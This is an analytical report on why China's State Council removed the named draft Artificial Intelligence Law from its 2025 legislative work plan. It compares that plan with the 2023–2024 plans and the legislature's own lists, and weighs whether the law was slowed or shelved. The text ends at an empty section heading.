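# China's State Council 2025 legislative work plan and the removal of the draft AI Law

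## What is a legislative work plan, and what does a place on it commit anyone to?

In 2023 and 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft Artificial Intelligence Law in its legislative work plan, the yearly list of laws and regulations it intends to work on. It released the 2025 plan on 14 May that year, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025). That plan left out the bill and kept only a general sentence about advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI. The AI Law had only ever been listed as a "preparatory" bill, which commits the government to fairly little, so its removal may be weak evidence for the common reading that China had slowed or shelved the law.

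### Who drafts, who reviews, who votes

Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee (NPCSC) can pass a law. The full congress meets for about a week each March, so the Standing Committee handles most laws.

Most bills start in a ministry, though. The ministry writes a draft, consults the affected departments, and sends the draft to the Ministry of Justice, which reviews it for the State Council. The State Council then approves the bill and submits it to the NPCSC, where a steering group called the Council of Chairpersons decides whether to put it on the agenda. Members normally debate a bill at three separate meetings before they vote. Two meetings are enough if everyone broadly agrees, and one is enough for a narrow, uncontroversial bill or an emergency.

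The Ministry of Justice can hold up a contested bill. The procedure rules in force when the 2025 plan came out, the State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2017), let its reviewers postpone or return a draft if the basic conditions for it are not yet in place, or if departments seriously disagree about its main provisions. The rules are written for regulations, but Article 34 extends them to bills bound for the legislature. A drafting ministry also needs the consent of the offices in charge of staffing, budgets or tax if its text changes the division of duties between departments or involves licensing, funding or tax breaks. A comprehensive AI law, a single national statute covering AI in general, would probably involve several of these.

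The same procedure rules require both the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council to approve the work plan before publication. The State Council's notice issuing the 2025 plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), opens by stating that both had agreed to it. The top leadership therefore approved a plan that did not include the AI Law. But the plan names 118 bills and regulations, so its approval is weak evidence that anyone at that level debated the AI Law.

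### Laws, regulations and ministry rules

National rules in China come in three grades. Laws rank highest, followed by administrative regulations, which the State Council can issue on its own authority, and then the rules of individual ministries. Only a law can create crimes and punishments or establish the basic civil system. A ministry cannot add to anyone's obligations or reduce their rights unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order provides a basis for it.

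China's best-known AI rules are at the lowest legal level. They cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis", roughly AI-generated or AI-altered media (January 2023), and generative AI services (August 2023). Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, classes all three as ministry rules in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). They bind companies but depend on higher statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Zhi says this "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵) approach, in which short instruments each deal with one problem, has answered new risks quickly. He also argues for eventually raising the provisions on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal grade, to give them more authority. This is one practical change that a comprehensive AI law could make but another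 ministry rule could not.

### What each kind of listing is worth

The State Council's 2025 plan has a main text, arranged by policy area, and an annex that sets out the individual projects. Between them they contain five levels of commitment:

| Level | Form in the 2025 plan | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled bill | 16 bills in the annex, each with a number and a drafting body | Finance Law (the central bank and three other financial agencies) |
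| Preparatory bill | 25 titles in one paragraph below them, with no numbers and no drafters | Telecommunications Law |
| Task in the main text only | A sentence in the main text, nothing in the annex | Outbound investment; AI |
| Catch-all | Three open categories at the end of the annex | Anything the Party leadership or the State Council assigns later |
| Unlisted project | One sentence telling ministries to go on studying it | None named |

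Regulations follow the same pattern, with 30 scheduled and 47 preparatory.

The named drafter probably matters more than the number. The Legislation Law makes the State Council's legislative affairs department, now the Ministry of Justice, responsible for checking how ministries carry out the plan, and it can follow up with a named drafter. A preparatory bill has no publicly named drafter, although some ministry may well be working on it.

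Even a scheduled bill is only a statement of intent. The State Council may adjust its plan during the year "according to actual conditions", and the procedure rules set no penalty for a late draft. Trivium China's *State Council's 2025 legislative agenda focuses on taxes and economic security* (2025), a note from a Chinese-policy research firm, called the plan a "laundry list" and warned that ministries might not finish the many early-stage items that year.

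Five of the 16 bills scheduled for 2025 are on the scheduled list again in the 2026 plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026): the Finance Law and the revisions of the bidding, central bank, water and road traffic safety laws. The Finance Law and the road traffic revision went to the NPCSC in 2026, a Ministry of Justice official said in Beijing News' *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (2026). The Water Law revision was at its second reading in August 2026, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Lawmakers adopted it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Although the bill had the highest level of commitment in the 2025 plan, its adoption came about a year and a half after the plan was published.

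A preparatory listing puts a bill in a queue without a date, although some bills move up within a year. The State Council sent 60 bills to the NPCSC between 2021 and 2025, an average of 12 a year, according to the justice ministry's count in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. The 2025 plan named 41 bills, which would take more than three years to clear at that pace even if nobody added to the list.

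A task that appears only in the main text, without even a title, does not necessarily rank below a preparatory bill. In 2025, outbound investment had one short sentence in the main text about advancing legislation, and nothing in the annex. A year later, the annex had a scheduled State Council regulation on outward investment, with three drafting bodies. The project never appeared on a preparatory list in between. It ended up as a regulation, and the Chinese word for "legislation" (立法) in these plans covers both laws and State Council regulations. A sentence about advancing AI legislation therefore leaves open which kind of instrument would result, whereas the title "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" specified a law.

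The last two rows of the table affect what can be inferred from a bill's absence from the plan. The catch-all covers projects that the Party leadership or the State Council assigns during the year, along with urgent work on reform, national security, foreign-related law and defence. The State Council told ministries to finish drafting and reviewing these as soon as possible, a stronger instruction than it gave for preparatory bills. It told ministries to continue research on projects they were already studying that were not in the plan. A bill's removal from the list is therefore not an order to stop work on it. The published text is also marked as abridged, with no indication of what the State Council left out.

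A revised version of the procedure rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). A justice ministry official told the *People's Daily* (Zhang, 2026) that the ministry must now weigh how mature and urgent each project is when it draws up the plan. Regulations that are urgent, narrow in scope and free of major dispute get a faster track. A law covering all of AI would fit that track poorly even if the same test applied to bills.

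### The legislature's own list

The NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC) publishes a separate work plan, and the Legislation Law requires the State Council to coordinate its projects with that plan. The *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025) lists 14 bills already under review, nearly all with the month of their next reading, and then 23 bills due for a first reading during the year. It has its own catch-all for reform, defence, national security and foreign-related law. It then lists 22 "backup projects" (预备审议项目) by title. NPC Observer (2024), a site that tracks the legislature, describes backup projects as bills that will most likely pass eventually but are unlikely to come up that year.

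The NPCSC's plan mentions AI in the same paragraph as the backup projects but ranks it one step below them. AI is listed as a subject, without a bill title, alongside fiscal reform and online wrongdoing. "Relevant parties" are to research and draft legislation on these subjects, with a review if circumstances allow. AI was in the same group in 2024, when the State Council was still naming a draft AI Law, so the NPCSC, which would have to pass the law, was already treating it as a research topic. The NPCSC's annual report in March 2025, two months before the State Council's plan appeared, also mentioned intensifying research on AI legislation, as translated in *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025* (Changhao, 2025).

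The State Council's and the NPCSC's plans often give the same bill different priority. Of the 16 bills the State Council scheduled for 2025, the NPCSC listed five only as backup projects: the revisions of the trademark, water and accountancy laws, and new laws on healthcare security and on fire and rescue personnel. A high place on one list is therefore weaker evidence of a bill's priority than a high place on both.

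An AI law could also be drafted without going through a ministry. Article 57 of the Legislation Law allows an NPC special committee or the NPCSC's own working body to organise the drafting of a law "of a comprehensive or fundamental nature", and a comprehensive AI law would seem to qualify. If either did so, the law might never return to the State Council's list of bills, and the NPCSC's plan would be the place to look for it.

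### The missing draft, and the drafts that circulate instead

The government has never published a draft of the AI Law. As of November 2026 China still had no unified national AI statute, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The lack of a public text is not unusual, because the NPCSC normally opens a bill for comment, for at least 30 days, only after considering it at a meeting, and no AI law has reached that stage.

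The drafts that people outside government can read are proposals by academics. The State Council "quietly announced" in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), and scholars soon offered their own texts. A research group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released a model law that August and has revised it since. The model law proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI activities that would need a government permit, with lighter treatment for everything else. An editor's note in the English version, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), calls it an "unofficial scholars' draft", but the title makes it easy to mistake for an official text.

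A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a scholars' draft in March 2024. The draft mainly proposed extra duties for developers and providers of "critical AI", a category that included systems used in critical infrastructure and sufficiently powerful foundation models. At least one more such draft exists, since Caixin tags its report with a "Zhejiang University version" of an AI law.

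For now, any article quoted from "China's draft AI law" was almost certainly written by professors. Some of their ideas could eventually appear in an official text, because officials can invite experts to help with a bill or entrust a research institution with drafting it.

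## What did the plans of 2023, 2024 and 2025 say about AI?

The sentence that replaced the draft AI Law in 2025 contains a phrase the legislature had been using since September 2023. The State Council may therefore have adopted the legislature's wording, though some of the evidence suggests otherwise.

### A named bill in 2023 and 2024

The State Council (2023) released its 2023 legislative work plan on 6 June. The annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), begins with 17 numbered bills, each with a drafting body, followed by an unnumbered paragraph of 34 more titles. That paragraph opens with 预备提请全国人大常委会审议 ("prepare to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation"). Its 25th title is 人工智能法草案 ("draft Artificial Intelligence Law"), for which the State Council named no drafter.

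Some English-language coverage presented submission as certain. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said that a draft AI law "will be submitted" to the NPCSC in 2023. The Chinese text uses 拟提请 ("plan to submit") only for the 17 numbered bills, and the weaker 预备提请 ("prepare to submit") for the AI Law. The mistake is easy to make because the paragraph that lists the AI Law has no heading of its own and sits under the heading for bills that the State Council plans to submit.

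Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), published the same day, was more accurate, describing the plan as including "preparing a draft" of an AI law for review. This is still slightly off, because the Chinese verb refers to preparing to submit a draft, which may or may not have been written yet.

The 2024 plan came out on 9 May, according to the State Council's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). In *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, Wininger (2024) counted 21 bills for submission to the NPCSC and 30 administrative regulations. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in July that the draft AI Law was a preparatory project for the second year running. Its account of the Chinese text is secondhand but specific.

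Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) repeated the misreading, stating that under the 2024 plan the State Council would submit the draft AI Law for review that year. The note is dated 16 April, more than three weeks before the State Council published the plan, so the firm may have had the 2023 plan in mind or edited the note later. The NPCSC's own 2024 plan, which NPC Observer (2024) dates to the day before the State Council's, scheduled 39 bills for review, and none was an AI law.

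### One sentence in 2025

The State Council's General Office issued the 2025 plan as circular 国办发〔2025〕17号, dated 4 May. AI comes up in the paragraph on science, education and culture. In that paragraph the State Council first named a trademark law revision for submission, then five preparatory bills on subjects such as teachers, broadcasting and cultural heritage, and a run of regulations. The paragraph ends:

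> 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作。
>
> "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence."

There is no AI entry in the annex, either among the 16 scheduled bills or among the 25 preparatory ones.

The sentence, which sets a general task, probably replaced the AI Law's title in the same spot. In the 2025 annex, the preparatory bills follow the order of the policy areas in the main text. If the 2023 annex did the same, the AI Law was the last bill in the science, education and culture group, because the next title, the Pharmacists Law, belongs with health.

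The new sentence has no bill title, and its verb is 推进 ("advance") instead of the old listing's "prepare to submit". Neither text gives a drafter. The new wording doesn't specify the kind of instrument or, because Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, how many there would be. A year later the State Council called more specifically for comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

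The only similar sentence in the 2025 plan is on outbound investment, 推进对外投资立法, "advance outbound investment legislation". The AI sentence adds 工作, "work", at the end. It may be marginally weaker, because "legislative work" could include research and consultation as well as drafting, but the extra word is weak evidence because officials add 工作 to such phrases very freely.

Little has been published in English about the 2025 plan. China Law Translate, a site founded by Jeremy Daum that publishes English versions of Chinese legal texts, does not appear to have translated it, so the literal translation above is based on the Chinese text. Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That is true, but a reader could take it to mean that the listing had stayed the same, when the bill's title had been removed.

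### What happened to the other 33 bills

It is easier to judge the removal of the AI Law by looking at the other preparatory bills of 2023. A comparison of the 2023 annex with the State Council's and the NPCSC's plans for 2025 gives the following picture, counting a few bills that officials had retitled in the meantime:

- 10 had moved up to the State Council's scheduled list, including the Healthcare Security Law and the revision of the Prisons Law.
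- 13 were still preparatory, including the Telecommunications Law and the Consumption Tax Law.
- 8 had already reached the NPCSC or were on its own list for a first reading in 2025.
- 3 had dropped out of both bodies' lists: the AI Law, the Pharmacists Law and an amendment to the law on animal and plant quarantine at the border.

It was unusual for a preparatory bill to disappear, but three did in 2025, including the AI Law. The State Council left a sentence in the main text for the AI Law but dropped the other two without comment, even though the legislature's five-year plan lists both among the bills it intends to take up by 2028. It is hard to read their absence in 2025 as a decision to abandon them, and the same caution applies to the AI Law.

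The State Council was still adding bills to its preparatory list when it removed the AI Law, so a shortage of space does not explain the removal very well. The list shrank from 34 bills in 2023 to 25 in 2025, but 12 of those 25, including revisions of the Electricity Law and the Blood Donation Law, had not been on the 2023 list.

### How much could the abridgement hide?

The public version of the 2025 circular has a note just below its date, 本文有删减 ("this text has deletions"). The full version sent to ministries could therefore, in principle, mention an AI bill that the public version omits.

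The annex headings give totals of 16 scheduled bills and 30 scheduled regulations, and the lists match those totals. If the State Council had cut an AI bill from the scheduled list, it would have had to renumber the entries and change the total. The paragraph on preparatory bills gives no total, so deleting a title there would leave no trace in the annex. But the main text names the same 25 preparatory bills, sorted by policy area, so an editor would have had to remove the title from both places.

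The State Council also had little apparent reason to hide a bill that it had named in public for two years and then publish a sentence on the same subject. The cuts more likely concern defence or national security projects, which the plan mentions only as open categories. Because the public text is abridged, it cannot prove that the full plan contained no AI bill, but the abridgement seems unlikely to explain the missing title.

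### The legislature never listed an AI law by name

The NPCSC released its five-year legislative plan on 7 September 2023, three months after the State Council first mentioned the AI Law. Such plans need the approval of the Communist Party's central leadership but do not bind the legislature (NPC Observer, 2023). The 2023 plan covers the term ending in 2028 and contains 130 bills. Category I has 79 bills that are ready enough to submit during the term, and Category II has 51 to submit once conditions allow. Category III contains subjects that need more research.

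The 130 do not include an AI law. The other 33 bills on the State Council's preparatory list of June 2023 are all included, a few under altered titles or as part of a related project. The two bodies' lists therefore differed on the AI Law from 2023, long before the State Council removed the title.

The five-year plan does mention AI, in a catch-all clause at the end of Category I. The clause lets the NPCSC take up any legislation needed to carry out the Party leadership's decisions in several areas, including 推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展, "advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence". That could mean a new law, an amendment or interpretation of an existing one, or a formal decision. The sentence on AI in the State Council's 2025 plan is open-ended in the same way.

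The NPCSC's annual plan for 2024, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划*, repeated much of the catch-all but left AI out of it. The plan instead listed 人工智能健康发展, "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", at the end of the paragraph on backup projects, with the instruction to press ahead with research and drafting (抓紧开展调研和起草工作). The subjects listed beside it, fiscal and tax systems and online governance, were both in Category III of the five-year plan, so the NPCSC was grouping AI with subjects it had judged unready for a bill. "Research topic" slightly understates AI's status in the plan, because the instruction covers drafting as well as research.

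That July, Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, told a conference in Beijing that AI legislation should proceed in phases. According to Geopolitechs' summary of the speech, Wang wanted to start by interpreting existing rules flexibly, for example on the use of copyrighted works to train large models. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular applications, as they had for connected vehicles. For urgent problems, Wang favoured short "small, fast and nimble" laws or amendments. Wang also expected general AI legislation, which would cover common and fundamental legal issues. But most of these steps do not require an AI Law, and a State Council sentence about "legislative work" describes them better than a bill title does.

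According to China Daily, the NPCSC promised more research on AI legislation in its March 2025 annual report, where it grouped AI with the digital economy and big data.

The NPCSC amended its 2025 work plan on 18 April, 16 days before the date on the State Council's circular. The AI phrase and the instruction attached to it are the same as in 2024, but the subjects around them changed. "Online governance" narrowed to "dealing with online wrongdoing". In 2024 the NPCSC was still researching a comprehensive law on finance, and a year later a bill titled the Finance Law was due for a first reading. A subject in this clause can therefore become a scheduled bill within a year, but AI remained in the clause.

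### Did the State Council adopt the legislature's phrase?

Among these plans, the phrase 人工智能健康发展 ("healthy development of AI") appeared first in the NPCSC's five-year plan, then in its annual plans for 2024 and 2025, and then in the sentence on AI in the State Council's 2025 plan. The Legislation Law requires the State Council to coordinate its plan with the NPCSC's, and the AI Law was the only preparatory bill of 2023 with no counterpart in the five-year plan. This is consistent with the State Council bringing its list into line with the NPCSC's.

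The 2024 plans don't fit this explanation well. The two bodies published them a day apart, yet the State Council's plan listed a draft AI Law, while the other listed AI as a subject for research and drafting. The duty to coordinate was already in force, so if the State Council did align its wording in 2025, something else must have prompted the change.

The State Council's 2025 preparatory list included three bills that are not named in the NPCSC's five-year plan or its 2025 plan: a Petitions Law, on how officials handle public complaints, and revisions of the Highway Law and the Blood Donation Law. The Petitions Law is the closest parallel to the AI Law. The five-year plan lists public complaints only as a Category III subject, so the State Council was naming a bill where the legislature had only a topic, as it had with AI in 2024. If the State Council had been trying to match the legislature's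 lists in general, it would presumably have removed the Petitions Law too.

Both bodies could also have taken the phrase from the Party. The central leadership approves the five-year plan and the State Council's annual plan, and the NPCSC first used the phrase in a clause about carrying out the leadership's decisions. "Healthy development" is a stock expression in Chinese policy writing, so the shared wording is weaker evidence of copying than a more distinctive phrase. The State Council also left out the NPCSC's instruction about research, drafting and possible review, and wrote only "advance legislative work".

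The State Council probably chose its 2025 wording knowing what the legislature had been using, since officials in both bodies coordinate these plans every year. We can't tell from the texts whether the State Council followed the NPCSC or both followed the Party leadership. From May 2025, both bodies treated AI as a subject for legislation without naming a law.

| Date | Body and document | Wording on AI | Level |
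| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | State Council, annual plan | 人工智能法草案 ("draft Artificial Intelligence Law") | Preparatory bill, one of 34 |
| September 2023 | NPCSC, five-year plan | 推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展 ("advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of AI") | Catch-all clause, no bill title |
| May 2024 | NPCSC, annual plan | 人工智能健康发展 ("the healthy development of AI") | Subject for research and drafting |
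| May 2024 | State Council, annual plan | Draft Artificial Intelligence Law, as reported by Geopolitechs | Preparatory bill |
| March 2025 | NPCSC, work report | More research on AI legislation, as reported by China Daily | Research, no bill title |
| April 2025 | NPCSC, annual plan as amended | 人工智能健康发展 ("the healthy development of AI") | Subject for research and drafting |
| May 2025 | State Council, annual plan | 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI") | Task in the main text only |

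## Did the new wording mean that China had slowed or shelved the AI law?

China had probably slowed its work on an AI Law by May 2025. Officials had been arguing for a gradual approach since at least July 2024, when the State Council still had the bill on its list, and this is better evidence of a slowdown than the new wording. The evidence that China had shelved the law is weak.

### How analysts read the change

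Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, report that the change has led "many" to conclude that China has paused its pursuit of a unified AI law. They were designing a university course, included only a short section on Chinese law, and don't say who holds this view. They connect it to the scholar Ding, who argued in 2024 that China should keep adapting its rules to particular contexts instead of rushing into a comprehensive law. Ding gave this advice before the wording changed, so the citation doesn't show whether China took it.

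Trivium China concluded only that the law had not gained priority. Its analysts still called it the "upcoming AI Law", so they evidently expected one.

AI Safety in China (2025), the newsletter of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gives the most detailed reading. It says the new wording "appears to mark a step back" from 2023 and 2024. It concludes that the law was still under consideration but not an urgent priority, and that policymakers preferred to start with quicker rules for specific needs.

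The newsletter drew on two essays that Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one of the scholars' drafts, had published in the *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*. According to its summary, Zhang argued that China's approach was evolving rather than stalling, since legislative plans are flexible and no single statute could make all the changes AI requires across the legal system. In Zhang's view, lawmakers could add AI provisions to bills already under way, pass short targeted rules, and build toward comprehensive legislation later.

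At least one part of this was already happening. The road traffic bill that the State Council scheduled for 2025 included provisions on intelligent driving, according to MLex's *China's State Council unveils its 2025 legislative agenda* (2025). This supports Zhang only mildly, since lawmakers would probably have covered driver assistance in the traffic law anyway. Zhang also had an interest in presenting the change as progress, having spent years on a draft AI law. But two official newspapers printed the argument, which suggests that the authorities found it at least acceptable.

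*China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) dates the delay earlier than the others did. It says China delayed its plans for a comprehensive law during what it calls the "Catch-Up Era", from late 2022 to early 2025, and made incremental changes to its existing rules instead. The State Council listed the draft AI Law twice in that period. If Carnegie is right, the government was already putting the law off while it kept the draft on the list, and the 2025 edit mostly brought the list into line with what officials were doing.

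A pause in work on a single statute and a decision to pass smaller rules first would look nearly the same from outside, because early drafting is not public. Abandonment is easier to test, since it should have led officials to stop calling for AI legislation, and they did not. On 12 May 2025, two days before the plan came out, the State Council's information office published a white paper on national security that called for faster AI-related legislation, as AI Safety in China reported. The white paper stressed agile governance and rapid response, which fits short rules better than one large statute. It is therefore good evidence that China had not given up legislating on AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone was drafting the AI Law.

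### Officials were cautious well before May 2025

The fullest official account of the thinking behind the law is Wang Hongyu's July 2024 speech, which recommended starting with existing law and short, specific rules. Geopolitechs points out that the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission has to approve such appearances, so the speech effectively gave the institution's view.

Wang accepted that AI raised problems of intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics, but saw no need to exaggerate the risks, and argued that pursuing safety too hard could hold back the technology and make China lose its competitive position. Wang cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled road vehicles and which critics often blame for the slow start of the British car industry. Judging by this example, Wang was probably more worried that China would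 pass a bad AI law than that it would pass one late.

After the speech, Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years, and that technical standards and other soft law would matter more in the meantime. The prediction has held so far, since the earliest date it allowed for a law was July 2026 and China still had none that November.

Later reports describe the same attitude. In November 2024, MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) described the legislature's approach as "tolerant, cautious and gradual" and said lawmakers saw a need to build more consensus. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) reported a "cautious stance" on a comprehensive law in the NPCSC's annual report of March 2025. The annual report listed AI as a subject for research alongside other emerging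 industries and did not single it out for an early law. The others included autonomous driving, aerospace and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft, in the translation by Changhao, who writes NPC Observer's newsletter.

The people who would have to pass the law had therefore shown no hurry in public for ten months before the State Council dropped the title. Wang's position has not changed much since then. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) found new priorities in an article Wang published that year, but also continuity with the 2024 speech.

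### Reasons officials gave, and reasons analysts infer

The State Council gave no reason in its plan for dropping the title, so any explanation of this edit is an inference. Officials have, however, explained their general caution.

Rivalry with the United States is part of the stated reasoning. Geopolitechs reports that Wang often brought up "major power competition", compared the American, European and Chinese approaches to AI legislation, and said that China should not blindly follow other countries. Wang's more technical reasons were that different uses of AI need different rules on risk and liability, and that a general law would have to fit with the existing statutes on personal information, cybersecurity and data security.

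Carnegie goes further than Wang, arguing that Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind. In its account, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 convinced them that China had fallen behind. The economy was also weak, with growth of about 3 per cent in 2022 and youth unemployment above 21 per cent by June 2023. A demanding new law would have been unattractive in those conditions.

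This explanation fits the delay of 2023 and 2024 better than the edit of May 2025. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model close to the best American ones, and by the Carnegie Endowment researchers' own account, the leadership had regained its confidence. But the economy had not recovered, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025. The researchers say that these two pressures now pointed in opposite directions and made policy harder to predict. Their theory was consistent with either a bolder AI law or a dropped one that spring, so the edit is weak evidence for it.

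Pressure from industry is another plausible cause. Companies cited American restrictions on advanced chips and China's lag behind its American rivals, and argued that existing laws were enough. MLex thought lawmakers seemed receptive. The 2023 rules on generative AI are a precedent. The April draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard that Carnegie calls effectively impossible to meet. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, and regulators softened the final version that July. Companies therefore had a motive and had apparently helped change a ministry rule, but that doesn't show they got a bill taken off the State Council's list.

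Disagreement between ministries may have mattered too. MLex says the internet, industry, technology, security and science regulators often have divergent agendas. Carnegie says the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has lost some of its dominance over AI policy to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Its researchers list the key agencies for the period from early 2025 as "TBD". A comprehensive law would have to settle who is in charge, and the Ministry of Justice can return a draft on which departments seriously disagree. Such disagreement would be an ordinary reason for a bill to stall, but it is a guess that this happened here.

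A proposed law on the low-altitude economy better shows how ministries argue in such cases. Delegates to the National People's Congress asked for the law in 2025. The regulators agreed in principle but replied that the industry was still at a critical stage of transition and that other countries had no mature experience to learn from, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. They preferred to address urgent needs with various instruments, including lower-level regulations. This is close to Wang's plan for AI. The point about foreign experience is weaker for AI because the European Union already has an AI Act, although Chinese officials may regard it mostly as a warning.

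### The case for an early law, and the case against

Many Chinese legal scholars wanted the law sooner. In 2024 a journal at Beihang University in Beijing published *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and six other legal scholars. The editors wrote in their introduction that faster AI legislation had become the mainstream view among academics, but that scholars still disagreed considerably about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

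The main argument for a single law is that the existing rules don't fit together. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that AI provisions scattered across many laws, with no common purpose, leave some conduct unregulated and put other conduct under several regulators at once. Wang wants a dedicated AI law whose purpose is to build trust. This is a real objection to the gradual approach, because more short rules could fill the gaps but would probably make the overlaps worse.

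Some legislators also wanted a law. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) notes that on 17 June 2025, a month after the plan came out, Legal Daily ran a front-page report on delegates who had proposed one. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) describes a proposal that would support innovation with state funding and favourable financial policies, and records it as "under deliberation".

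That label makes the proposal sound more advanced than it was. Any 30 delegates can submit a bill, and Changhao (2025), in *May 2025*, counted 268 legislative proposals from delegates and their delegations in March 2025. The NPC's committees report on these proposals at the end of the year, and when those reports came out, Changhao found no meaningful update on the AI Law. However, the NPCSC has been steering delegates away from bills that don't match official priorities, so an AI law was apparently still an acceptable thing to ask for.

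Critics of an early law usually argue that it would soon be out of date. In a May 2026 interview with Fudan University, the scholar Yao Xu warned that a rushed law might fail to keep pace with the technology and have limited effect. Yao pointed to the European Union, which adopted strict requirements on training data and then, in 2025, proposed relaxing some of them. The essay *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues instead that people who want early, strict and all-round regulation tend to treat AI as uniform and its risks as arriving all together, when the risks vary with the stage of development, the capability and the setting.

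Supporters have tried to answer the first objection. The third version of the Academy of Social Sciences group's model law came out on 29 March 2025 and added a mechanism for evaluating and adjusting policy as AI changes, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). Zhang Linghan's *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI Law does China need?", 2024) proposed a statute to promote development, modelled on the general provisions of a code, with detailed rules added gradually.

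The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A short law that defined terms, divided responsibilities between regulators and set general duties would go out of date fairly slowly, and would deal with much of the overlap that Wang Yi complains of. The objections apply mostly to a long law with detailed risk categories. Zhang proposed a general statute in 2024 and defended the gradual approach in 2025, with little contradiction between the two. In a 2026 article for China Daily, Zhang described short, targeted rules as part of a transition toward a "more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework".

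### What became of bills that kept or lost their place

The State Council's own lists are a useful check on all this. Of the 34 preparatory bills of 2023, 11 were missing from the 2025 annex, most of them because they had moved ahead:

| What had happened | Bills |
| --- | --- |
| Passed in 2024 | Amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law |
| Before the NPCSC by April 2025 | Revisions of the Anti-Unfair Competition, Fisheries and Civil Aviation Laws; new laws on national parks and hazardous chemicals |
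| On the NPCSC's agenda for 2025 | Revision of the law on urban residents' committees |
| No sign of submission | AI Law; Pharmacists Law; amendment on animal and plant quarantine at the border |

Changhao marks the five bills in the second row as already pending before the NPCSC. Lawmakers passed the national parks and residents' committees laws during 2025 (Changhao, 2025, *Year in Review*).

Including the 10 that the State Council had scheduled, 18 of the 34 bills had moved forward in two years. Even if the AI Law's title had stayed in the 2025 plan, that alone would not have meant progress. According to China IP Law Update's translation of the 2026 plan, five of the 13 bills that were still preparatory in 2025 became scheduled bills, including the revisions of the Teachers Law and the Customs Law. The other eight, nearly a quarter of the original 34, were still waiting after three years.

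The State Council also left three of its 25 preparatory bills from 2025 off its 2026 list: the Petitions Law and two laws on culture and heritage. Some of them may have moved to the NPCSC's own list, as the trademark revision did. The Petitions Law was the closest parallel to the AI Law in 2025. Its removal a year later makes it a little more plausible that the State Council was revising its list to match the legislature's, starting with the AI Law.

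The three cases show which outcomes are possible after a bill keeps its title in a plan, loses it or gets only a sentence. They are too few to estimate the AI Law's chances, and they don't explain why officials changed its listing.

The Telecommunications Law kept its title and was listed as a preparatory bill in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but it never reached the scheduled list during that period. Its continued listing did not mean that the bill was advancing.

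The State Council's plans listed the Pharmacists Law as preparatory in 2023, omitted it in 2025 and listed it as preparatory again in 2026. A bill's absence from one year's plan therefore does not necessarily mean that officials no longer want it, although the Pharmacists Law returned only to the bottom of the queue.

Of the three cases, outbound investment offers the most hope for quick movement on AI, because it went from one sentence in 2025 to a scheduled regulation in 2026. It is also the least comparable case, because a comprehensive AI law, unlike a regulation, would need approval from the NPCSC, and NPCSC officials had been recommending patience since 2024.

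## What has China legislated on AI since, and is a comprehensive law back on the agenda?

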